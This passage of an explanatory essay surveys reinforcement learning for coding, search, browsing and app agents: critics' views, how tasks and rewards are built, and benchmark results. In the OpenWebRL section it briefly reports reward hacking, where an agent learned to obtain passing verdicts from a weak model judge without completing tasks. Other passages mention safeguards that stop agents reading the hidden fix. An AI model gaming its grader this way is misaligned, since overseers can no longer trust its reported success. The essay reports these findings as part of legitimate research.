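Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist, has given RL a small role for years. He compares learning to a cake. Self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts some parts of its input from others, is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing, and RL is the cherry. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2022) estimates roughly that RL supplies "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and self-supervised learning millions. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) complained that RL needs "insane amounts of trials".

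The cake analogy describes how developers build agents well. Pretraining is self-supervised and comes first, and RL takes a much smaller share of DeepSeek's published budgets. The bit counts are less persuasive as a measure of what a system learns, because most of the bits in a video frame are useless detail. LeCun makes this point himself in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, arguing that a system should discard whatever it cannot predict. A few bits about whether a patch works may be more useful to a coding agent than many bits about anything else.

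His better-known claim is that scaling up language models alone will not produce human-level AI, which he makes in May 2025 remarks transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. By December he had extended this claim to post-training. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he dismisses the plan to add synthetic data, hire thousands of people for post-training and "invent new tweaks on RL" as a path to superintelligence. He still held this view in 2026, when the description of Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) reported that he considers the approach a dead end, though one that yields useful products. He expects machines to match people in every domain one day, and he chairs AMI Labs, a company working on an alternative approach.

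That alternative centres on a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A system can use the model to simulate sequences of actions and choose one that reaches its goal. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that a plain language model does no such search and produces one token after another. Some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, which he calls "a very primitive form" of search. He would rather search among abstract representations, which leave out unpredictable detail. He is fairly relaxed about RL itself. He says that it assigns credit for a result to the moves that led there, and that a system can check its own work when a model writes programs or proofs, though he thinks a person more often has to judge the result.

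LeCun applies the argument to agents in an interview with Gamble, *AI for the Real World*. He says an agent can be reliable only if it can predict what a sequence of actions will do, and that he can't understand how anyone thinks of building one without that ability.

LeCun's objection is probably the most testable claim any of the sceptics has made about agents, and coding is a hard case for it. The agent with the date bug didn't need to foresee that its first fix would fail, because it could run the tests, and a mistake in the sandbox did no harm. An agent that can undo its actions can try them instead of predicting their results. The objection is much stronger for an agent that sends an email, buys a ticket or deletes a live database, because it gets no second attempt.

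LeCun has some evidence from robotics that his own approach works. The V-JEPA 2 paper, whose abstract Language Log reprints, describes a model that learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories used the model to pick up and place objects by planning, without training data from either laboratory and without a reward. This task is very different from repairing software, but the result bears on a point where LeCun and Sutton agree, that the missing ability is learning a model of the world and planning with it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no example of this, but V-JEPA 2 looks like a modest one.

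### Old abilities and rising costs

Yang Yue and colleagues raised a narrower doubt in 2025. They argued that RL with verifiable rewards makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but doesn't extend what it can do. When they gave trained models and their base models many attempts at each problem, the base models caught up. By contrast, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

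A model that fixes a certain bug in 2% of its attempts has about an 87% chance of fixing it at least once in a hundred attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, Yue and colleagues would say that it has gained no new ability, but a programmer who wants one working patch would care little whether the ability is new. If Yue and colleagues are right, RL could still make agents usable, but it would depend on pretraining or distillation to make harder tasks possible.

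Ord argues that RL learns less per unit of compute as tasks grow, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information and a longer task needs more computation to produce it. He also argues that each further gain takes a very large increase in training. Karpathy's straw and LeCun's cherry also rest on how little information the reward carries, but they lead to different advice. If Karpathy is right, a better way to assign credit would fix much of the problem. Ord's argument is about what laboratories can expect for their money in the meantime, and it is compatible with the early gains having been real.

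### What each view predicts

Most of the predictions in the table follow from the arguments above, and their holders have not made them as forecasts.

| Who | What they doubt | What this predicts for coding and browsing agents | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | The algorithm: one score for every step | Progress where a program can check success, at the cost of far more attempts than a person needs | A single final score that trains agents as efficiently as good step-by-step credit |
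| Sutton | The base model: it imitates, has no goal in the world and stops learning | Agents that get no better at a job by doing it, and that lose out to systems that keep learning | Language-model agents that hold their lead over such systems for years |
| LeCun | The destination: no human-level intelligence without a world model | Useful products that stay unreliable where actions are unfamiliar or cannot be undone | Agents that handle such actions reliably without a separate world model |
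| Yue and colleagues | The algorithm: whether it adds abilities | More success on the first attempt, but no new tasks within reach | Tasks that a trained agent solves and its base model never does, however often it tries |
| Ord | The economics: little information per unit of compute | Gains that cost more and more as tasks get longer | Steady gains on long tasks without a steep rise in cost |

The success of coding agents since late 2025 counts against Karpathy's earlier opinion of agents, but not against any of the doubts in the five rows. LeCun's position is the hardest to test, because he gives no date or benchmark for human-level intelligence, and a product can be very useful without reaching it. Evidence from agents can settle only his prediction about reliability.

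The disagreements concern six questions. The first is whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has. Yue and colleagues say the latter, while Karpathy thinks RL can lead a model to solutions that would not occur to a person. The second is how far an agent can get by imitation. Sutton considers imitation the wrong place to start, and Karpathy, though amazed by how much it achieved, still ranks it below RL. The third is whether a single score carries enough information to train an agent on a long task, and the fourth is how fast costs rise as developers scale up training. Ord's case depends on the answers to both. The fifth is how to check an agent's work. A program can check code and proofs, but most work has no such test, and Karpathy's story about the judge suggests that a language model is a poor substitute. The sixth is whether an agent that has practised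 on repositories and websites can do other kinds of work, or learn a new job after its training ends.

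## Coding agents trained against tests

Repairing software suits RL unusually well because a test can run the changed code and check what it does, so a patch can pass even if it looks nothing like the one a programmer wrote. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write patches without using such tests. To avoid the cost of running code, it scored each patch by comparing its text with the accepted one. In a variant that gave credit only for an exact match, the average reward was still close to zero when training ended, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. A similarity score between 0 and 1 worked better, but it still gives a correct patch a lower score if its text differs from the accepted one.

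Old code also supplies tasks in bulk. Wei and colleagues collected about 11 million merged pull requests from GitHub (a pull request is a proposed change to a project, with the discussion around it). Tasks with tests that run are much scarcer, because somebody has to get each old version of the software to install. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, drew on four open collections with a total of 27,661 such tasks, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes an effort to build millions of them.

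A failed run also gives the agent information, usually an error message it can read before acting again. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RL inside OpenHands, an open-source harness, where the agent locates a fault, proposes a patch, runs the tests and tries again. The message helps only with the current attempt because the training code masks it when updating the model.

### From an old bug fix to a training task

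Suppose that the date bug came from a real project, and that a programmer fixed it years ago. To turn the fix into a task, an engineer takes the repository as it was just before the fix and installs it in a container, an isolated environment that a program can start, copy and throw away. The bug report becomes the prompt and the tests become the verifier. Song and colleagues call the tests that reproduce the bug, such as the one for 29 February, fail-to-pass tests. Those for behaviour that already worked, such as the handling of the year 1900, are pass-to-pass tests. The reward is

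$$R(\tau) = \prod_{u \,\in\, U_{\text{fail}} \,\cup\, U_{\text{pass}}} V(C', u),$$

where $V(C', u)$ is 1 if test $u$ passes on the repository $C'$ as the agent left it, and 0 if it fails. One failure anywhere makes the whole product zero.

Some old fixes make unfair tasks. The tests may call a new function whose name isn't in the bug report, so the agent would have to guess it. Golubev and colleagues removed such tasks, along with any whose accepted fix changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines.

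The agent must not see the answer either. The tests that came with the fix stay hidden until the end, although the agent can run the tests the project already had. The project's version history may also contain the fix, so Song and colleagues disabled the two commands that display the history.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a project with the Agentica team, gives its agent much the same tools as Golubev and colleagues gave theirs. When the agent submits its solution, the environment runs a selection of both kinds of test and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass within five minutes. Each training step used 64 tasks with eight attempts each, so 512 containers ran at once. Running several experiments at the same time raised the total into the thousands, which crashed the software that managed the containers.

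The work described from here on uses the update from the first section, and silent groups are again a problem. Song and colleagues ran strong models between three and twelve times on each task and found that most tasks were either always solved or always failed. When Together AI tried two other task collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, its model also often failed every attempt at a task, and its scores improved little.

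### The same model before and after

Most of these projects report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people have checked. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in 2026 (a later section explains why), but they can still show how much one model improved in one harness. Golubev and colleagues used a harness modelled on SWE-agent, and the other two projects in the table used versions of R2E-Gym. All figures are percentages of issues solved in a single attempt.

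| Project | Model | As released | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4 | 20.5, on its own successful rollouts | 39.0 |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 23 | no fine-tuning | 42.2 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | below 10 | 57.8, on stronger models' rollouts | 61.4 |

The first row separates the effects of RL and fine-tuning most clearly, because no stronger model supplied any examples. RL added 18.5 points, about twice as much as fine-tuning. Golubev and colleagues also tested on tasks from May and June 2025 that they had kept out of training. The first stage of RL raised the score on the May tasks from 22.5% to 36.5%. The second stage doubled the maximum number of turns and roughly doubled the context, but the May score fell to 35.0%, a change within the margin of error. The three points this stage added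 on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come partly from evaluating the final model with a longer context.

Together AI trained its model with RL alone, using about 4,500 tasks and 64 H100 GPUs for six days, or roughly 9,200 GPU hours. Training raised the model's score from 23% to 42.2%. Together AI reached its headline figure of 59% by also making 16 attempts at each issue and using other models and generated tests to choose one.

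Song and colleagues provide the best counterexample to the idea that agents need RL. Fine-tuning their model on about 12,600 successful rollouts by two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, raised its score by about 48 points. RL then added 3.6 points, though a model that already solves 57.8% of the issues has less room to improve. Imitation works very well when a good teacher is available, but somebody has to train the teacher first. GLM-4.6 comes from Zhipu, which relies on RL for its own agents, so the student was probably imitating some behaviour that RL had produced.

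RL can still add a lot after a model has learned from a good teacher. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests instead of patches. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. Qwen3.5-35B initially wrote such tests for 22.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, rising to 39.6% after SFT on a teacher's rollouts and 62.2% after RL. The paper's explanation is that SFT teaches the model to explore a repository and submit its work in the right form. More of its attempts are then valid and their results differ, so RL can learn from the differences. But when Together AI fine-tuned its model on rollouts from Anthropic's Claude models in four different ways, 100 iterations of RL after each brought no improvement. Nobody has established why, and a good SFT stage evidently doesn't guarantee that RL will add much.

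Wei and colleagues compared SFT and RL starting from the same Llama model. They gave each version the files that needed changing and asked for a single patch. The original model solved 5.4% of the issues, the SFT version 29.6% and the RL version 34.8%. Much of the improvement over the original model came from formatting, because only 12.2% of its patches were in the required form, compared with about 96% for both trained versions. RL's lead of 5.2 points over SFT is therefore a better estimate of what RL contributed than its lead of 29 points over the original model. About 44% of the original model's correctly formatted patches solved the issue, compared with about 36% of the RL version's, but the original model probably managed the format mostly on easier issues, so this doesn't mean that RL made it worse at repair. Wei and colleagues also report a better-known score of 41.0%, for which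 the model wrote 500 patches per issue and a separate procedure chose among them.

### What changes in the agent's behaviour

There is much less evidence on how training changes the way agents work. Together AI found that, during training, the agent's responses became shorter on average and it took more steps per attempt. It also describes an agent that considers edge cases and looks for the project's existing tests after a fix, but it supports this with examples and no counts.

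Part of the measured change may come from a rule that Together AI added. The rule excluded from the update any attempt that ran out of context, steps or time, even if its patch passed. Without it, an agent that fixed the bug in ten steps and then edited random files until the limit would have every step reinforced. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, the rule prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. But Golubev and colleagues found that discarding overlong attempts could encourage loops, and Cursor, which trains its own Composer models for its code editor, found no benefit from discarding them in small trials.

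Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also shows that passing tests is not enough to make an agent pleasant to use. At one point the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them. Its reward now includes terms for coding style and communication, and penalties for length and for things like leaving a to-do list unfinished.

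These extra terms affect the update. Suppose all eight attempts pass the tests and one loses a hundredth of a point for untidy comments. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now tiny, so the untidy attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it alone had failed the tests. Cursor omits the division for this reason.

It also trains the agent to work within its limited memory. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from it, and the final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions. The report finds that this consistently produces fewer errors than asking for summaries with a separate prompt, and uses far fewer tokens.

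### Scores in 2026 and the harnesses behind them

Cursor used this kind of training for Composer 2, a commercial model. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and continued pretraining it on mostly code. After a short SFT phase, Cursor ran large-scale RL in the same harness that customers use. The table gives results from March 2026. Where a cell has two figures, the first is Cursor's measurement and the second is the model developer's own.

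| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 58.2 |
| Composer 2 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 | 36.0 |

Cursor measured the scores itself in the Cursor harness, except for the 58.0 for Opus, which it took from a public leaderboard where the model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of GitHub issues in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests varied command-line tasks. CursorBench is Cursor's own set of tasks, drawn from its engineers' work.

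On CursorBench, training raised Kimi K2.5's score by 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points in Cursor's harness, but it nearly disappears when measured against the score of 73.0 that Kimi's developer reports. Some of what Composer learned may therefore be how to work in Cursor's harness, which is useful to Cursor's customers but a smaller achievement than getting better at programming.

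These before-and-after figures also don't show how much of the gain came from RL rather than the other training. In a side experiment on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor tried three amounts of continued pretraining, each followed by the same SFT and RL, and found that a lower loss before RL predicted a higher reward after it. So the pretraining probably accounts for part of the gain. During RL, the average score on held-out tasks rose, and so did the score for the best of several attempts. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, interprets this as evidence that the model was learning new solutions. Golubev and colleagues saw a similar rise with ten attempts, from 43.0% to 58.4%. Yue and colleagues would dispute Rush's interpretation, and the section on new abilities covers that argument.

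Newer models have replaced some of those in the table. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, which it sells through its own editor, in much the same way. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked third on the Coding Agent Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and first on that company's hard version of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

Cursor thinks scores on public benchmarks correlate only loosely with real usefulness. The median task in its own benchmark, CursorBench, involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual, and its description is much shorter. In one example, a developer complains that a job reports failure after its retries have succeeded, points to some code and logs, and asks for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the real fault is in a tool that translates the code before it runs.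 Cursor has an obvious interest in a benchmark on which its own model does well, but the difference in task size is very large and easy to measure.

### From passing tests to releasing software

Even when a patch is correct, somebody has to review it, combine it with other changes and decide when to release the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They distinguish autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

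The effect shrinks at almost every stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Commits, the bundles of changes that developers record, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. Agents that work alongside a developer show the same pattern, with 741% more lines, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the study did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves.

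Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains. They model each stage as a combination of the output $X$ of the stage before it and new human effort $H$, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If the two inputs had equal weight (a simplification for the sake of the example), a single stage would produce

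$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

With $X = H = 1$, the output is 1. If $X$ then grows without limit while human effort stays the same, the output approaches $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26, so an endless supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

Developers who adopt a new tool may be entering a busy period anyway. The study addresses this by matching developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. It cannot isolate how much of the effect comes from RL, because it measures whole products, and the earliest of them, GitHub's autocomplete, came out in 2022, before reasoning models. Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, and other work that found improvements of 35 to 40%.

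They also looked for the extra software in four places where people download it, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't grown in any. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, so it would miss any effect agents have there.

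## Agents trained to search, browse and use software

Search, browsing and software-use tasks usually lack the tests that often come with a bug fix, so developers score the agent in other ways. They compare a short answer, such as one to a history question, with a known answer. They inspect the state the agent left behind, such as the order in a shop's database after a request to return a pair of shoes. Or they ask another model to judge the attempt. RL can use any of these scores, but each method produces different kinds of scoring errors.

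### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to mark

BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify. The writers also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent couldn't answer them. The question writers for *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, had similar rules. Each question must have only one correct answer, which must be supported by public text and not change over time. A direct search should not find the answer.

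Questions like these made it practical to train agents to do web research. An agent may read dozens of pages, but marking its answer takes one comparison with the reference answer. The answers are hard to guess, so a correct one is decent evidence that the agent found the right page. Developers can also produce such questions in bulk by starting from a fact and working backwards to a question, as DeepSeek did for its search tasks. BrowseComp itself is a test, not a training set, and *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that its questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, where a model may come across them.

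The format also leaves out much of what people mean by research. Someone who asks whether a drug is safe wants an agent to weigh conflicting studies, and a grader can't judge that by checking it against a short reference answer.

### One search, from question to reward

Jin and colleagues, whose Search-R1 agent appeared in the first section, print several complete rollouts. In one, the agent is asked where the company that distributed the rapper XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. It reasons that it first needs to identify the company, then writes a search query containing the single's title and the word "distributed". The search returns a passage according to which Empire Distribution released a mixtape called *Revenge* in 2017.

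The agent needed the result of its first search to write its second query, "Empire Distribution location". The passage returned by the second search says that the company is headquartered in San Francisco. The agent answers "San Francisco, California", which ends the rollout.

During training, the agent receives its only reward at this point. A program compares its answer with the reference, "San Francisco, California", and returns 1 because they match. As with the date bug, that one score applies to everything the agent wrote, including both queries.

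The reward also doesn't depend on whether the evidence supports the answer. In one rollout, the question was about a single, but the passage described a mixtape of the same name, and the agent treated them as the same release. In another, the agent correctly identified the older of two baseball executives, but it gave one of them a birth date that doesn't appear in any passage the paper prints.

Exact matching can also reject good answers. When Jin and colleagues asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the agent found that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer" and scored 0 because the reference answer was "The Blue Album". A judging model would probably accept either answer.

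### What training adds to a search engine

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on two collections of questions, then tested them on those two and five others. The search engine returned three passages at a time from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the larger model's average percentage of exact matches.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B | Average over seven datasets |
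|---|---|
| Answering directly | 18.1 |
| Prompting the model to search as it reasons (two methods) | 20.6 and 23.9 |
| RL without a search engine | 27.6 |
| One automatic search before answering | 30.4 |
| RL with a search engine | 43.1 |

Access to search was not enough. The untrained model did worse when it could decide what to search for than when a program simply searched for the question. After RL, it did much better than with either method, and it had learned to search more often. The gain was smaller for the three-billion-parameter model, which went from 27.0% with one automatic search to 32.5% with RL. (A later section discusses an experiment by Zhai and colleagues on HotPotQA, one of the two training collections, which asks whether such training adds abilities.)

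These results also strengthen the case for masking text the model did not write. On the larger model, removing the mask cut the average from 43.1% to 34.3%, a far bigger drop than *ZeroSearch* found on a smaller model. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward eventually collapsed, while PPO's stayed stable.

A frozen copy of Wikipedia is an easy place to practise because its pages never change or fail to load, and most of the questions need only a few searches. Commercial agents have to work on the open web. When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it said that it had trained the agent end to end with RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. A month earlier, it had said that its computer-using agent, which looks at screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard, combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through RL. These descriptions don't show how much RL contributed.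 Open projects are better evidence of that because they publish scores from before and after RL training.

### Web pages, with a model as judge

Many website tasks don't end in a short answer. In *WebRL* (2024), Qi, Liu and colleagues trained agents in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for research, and trained a language model to judge whether the agent had completed the task. The model read the instruction, the agent's actions and the final page, and the reward was 1 if it assigned "yes" a higher probability than "no". They had few training tasks, so after each phase they generated new ones from those the agent had failed.

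Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 4.8% to 42.4% on a test set covering five websites. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4-Turbo, without this training, scored 17.6%. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with those sites, since the agent practised in the same environment. In 2025, *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues) simplified the method to RL on whole rollouts with a reward for success or failure, and found that a warm-up stage of imitation was important.

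In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) moved the training to live websites. Their agent sees a screenshot and some text about the browser, and can click, type, scroll and switch tabs. They first fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 412 successful rollouts by a much larger one, then ran RL on about 2,200 tasks. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, judged each attempt from the final response, recent screenshots and the action history. The table gives success rates in percent on three benchmarks that use real websites.

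| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, as released | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| After RL | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the larger model it imitated | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 70.9 | 58.3 | 24.7 |

RL added an average of 16 points to what fine-tuning had achieved, and it took the small model past the model it had imitated. Imitation alone left it well behind. But the warm-up mattered, especially for hard tasks. On the hardest part of Online-Mind2Web, RL after fine-tuning raised the success rate by 22.3 points, compared with 2.3 points when RL started from the original model. (How to divide compute between the two stages is a question for a later section.)

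The comparison with OpenAI is weaker evidence because Yang and colleagues copied OpenAI's scores from earlier work, and live websites may have changed since then. The preview is also an old product, so the table doesn't show how OpenAI's current agents perform.

After training, the agent took an average of 8.9 steps per task, down from 14.0, but wrote more at each step. Yang and colleagues searched its reasoning for wording typical of certain habits and found that the share of steps in which it diagnosed an obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. The trained agent still outperformed the original model when each had four attempts at a task, but four attempts are too few to settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

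These results depended on which model judged the agent's work. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge instead of GPT-4.1, the training reward rose but actual performance fell, because the agent had learned to get passing verdicts from the judge without completing the task. They then trained a judge the same size as Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts. Training with this judge was stable, and the resulting agent scored almost the same on average as the one trained with GPT-4.1.

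Karpathy had guessed that training against a language-model judge would work for only 10 or 20 steps. The main run here lasted 90 rounds of training and was still improving after 80. But his example involved a judge that graded partial solutions, and deciding whether a shopping basket contains the right item is probably easier. The new judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of a separate set of rollouts, but that figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4.1 was wrong.

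Training an agent only on its own successful rollouts is a simpler method that can also work with a judge. In *WebGym* (2026), it raised an agent's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9%.

### Everyday apps with a final state to inspect

Office and household software often leaves a record that a program can check. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained an agent in AppWorld, which simulates nine apps for tasks such as email, shopping and payments. The agent writes short Python snippets that call the apps' 457 functions, and reads what they return, instead of clicking through screens.

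In one example, a user owes Alice and Bob money for a trip and asks the agent to pay them. The agent searches the user's messages and finds that one of two contacts called Alice has asked for a third of a $330 hotel bill. It looks up her account, sends her $110, and does the same for Bob. Tests check that the agent made the changes the user wanted, that it changed nothing else, and that its final answer is right if the task asked for one.

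Chen and colleagues call their algorithm LOOP. It resembles GRPO, but it compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts at the task and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For attempt $k$ of $K$, the advantage is

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} R_i.$$

The reward $R_k$ is the fraction of the tests that the attempt passes. Suppose five of six attempts pass half the tests and the sixth passes 80%. None of them completes the task, so an all-or-nothing reward would give every attempt an advantage of zero. With partial credit, the best attempt gets an advantage of $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.30$ and each of the others gets $0.5 - 0.56 = -0.06$.

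The agent receives partial credit only during training. The scores in the table show the percentage of tasks it fully completed, and the stricter scenario score requires it to complete all three versions of a task. The harder test set includes apps that were not in training.

| Agent | Normal tasks | Normal scenarios | Harder tasks | Harder scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, as released | 39.2 | 18.6 | 21.0 | 7.5 |
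| Fine-tuned on the reference solutions | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned repeatedly on its own successes | 58.3 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI o1, not trained in AppWorld | 61.9 | 41.1 | 36.7 | 19.4 |
| Trained with LOOP | 71.3 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 26.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter model outperformed o1 after training on only 24 scenarios (72 tasks). Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of overfitting to the variety of the model's attempts. When they ran the trained agent 100 times on one task, it succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those successes used different sequences of function calls. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, lowered the score on normal tasks from 71.3% to 61.9%.

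The poor result from imitating the reference solutions fits the earlier point that finished work doesn't show how to work out what to do, although some other fault in that fine-tuning could also have contributed. Training the model on its own successful attempts helped much more, but LOOP, which also learns from failures, did better still.

Training changed how the agent worked. In one task, it had to remind the user's roommates about unpaid requests. The original model assumed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people, while the trained one looked them up in the phone's contacts. Across many tasks, words like "assuming" almost disappeared from its reasoning. That alone might be only a change in vocabulary, but the trained agent also consulted the apps' documentation about 60% more often and was about a third as likely to give up after a failed call.

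An agent that fails three tasks in ten is still a poor choice for handling payments unsupervised. The reward used in training may contribute to this problem. An agent that pays the right friend but also sends money to a stranger might fail only the test for unwanted changes and keep most of its reward, even though a user would not consider the attempt mostly successful.

### Practising where mistakes have consequences

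Unlike a coding container, a live website belongs to someone else and keeps changing. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were out of date or could no longer be verified. *DynaWeb* (2026) lost others because some sites blocked its location or IP address. Yang and colleagues also had to deal with pop-ups, redirects and bot detection, and their official test scores rely on a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs.

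These failures add noise to the reward, since an agent may do everything right and still fail because a page doesn't load. Yang and colleagues record the causes of failures and discard silent groups. This removes many groups in which every attempt failed because of the website, but an occasional website failure in a mixed group still counts against the agent.

Agents training on real websites can take actions that can't be undone. The main OpenWebRL run collected about 54,000 rollouts. If one in a thousand rollouts in a run of that size accidentally placed a real order, the developer would have about 54 orders to return. In a simulated shop, the developer could cancel them all by restoring the database.

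Waiting for pages to load also makes rollouts slow. Yang and colleagues save time by letting the agent issue several commands in one turn, such as selecting a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. This is risky if an early command fails, and the agent trained with LOOP learned to send several pieces of code at once much less often. OpenWebRL reduces the risk by reporting the result of each command in text. Without these reports, success rates fell by five to eight points. Yang and colleagues also trained with a limit of 15 steps before raising it to 30, which took less compute and worked better than starting with 30.

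Simulated environments avoid many of these problems, but they need a lot of engineering. *WEBSERV* (2025) points out that agents sharing a web server can interfere with one another and destabilize training. If one agent deletes a product while another is trying to buy it, the second gets a low score because of the first agent's action. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues changed WebArena so that one server could run many browsers at once, and added a full reset of each site after every rollout.

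A simulation also contains only the difficulties its developers thought to include. Chen and colleagues note that AppWorld lacks temporary failures, ambiguous or impossible requests, scams, and any way to ask the user for confirmation. An agent trained there has no opportunity to learn to check with the user before sending money.

In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent that talks to simulated shoppers. The agent earned the main reward only if the final database was correct and it had told the customer what they needed to know. During training, one language model studied the agent's failures and another wrote new tasks to target them. For example, if the agent kept choosing the wrong version of a product, it got requests involving several similar ones. To make sure each task was possible, the second model first carried out a valid series of actions in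 the environment and then wrote a request to fit it. The agent's success rate on a retail benchmark rose from 66.4% to 74.9%.

A neural network can also simulate the environment by predicting what the agent would see after each action. Nobody has to write the simulation by hand, and the agent's mistakes in it have no real consequences. *DynaWeb* uses such a model to train web agents, and reports better results on most live sites than supervised training, ordinary RL or looking ahead at test time. This gives some support to LeCun's view that agents benefit from predicting the results of their actions, although *DynaWeb* uses the predictions for training. However, the network may invent a page or a button that the real site doesn't have, and the agent may learn to rely on it.

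*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have established ways to check whether a synthetic environment is correct, but have done much less work on how closely it resembles the real environment it simulates. For example, a simulated shop can process every order correctly and still prepare an agent poorly for a real one.

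## Whether training adds abilities or only reliability

RL raised the single-attempt score of Golubev and colleagues' coding agent from 20.5% to 39.0%. The agent may have learned to fix bugs it could never fix before, or it may have become more consistent at fixing bugs it already fixed sometimes. The score would rise in either case, so researchers distinguish the two by giving a model many attempts at the same task and checking whether it ever succeeds.

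### Measuring what a model can do at all

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$, so researchers make $n$ attempts, count the successes $c$, and estimate pass@k for any $k$ up to $n$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

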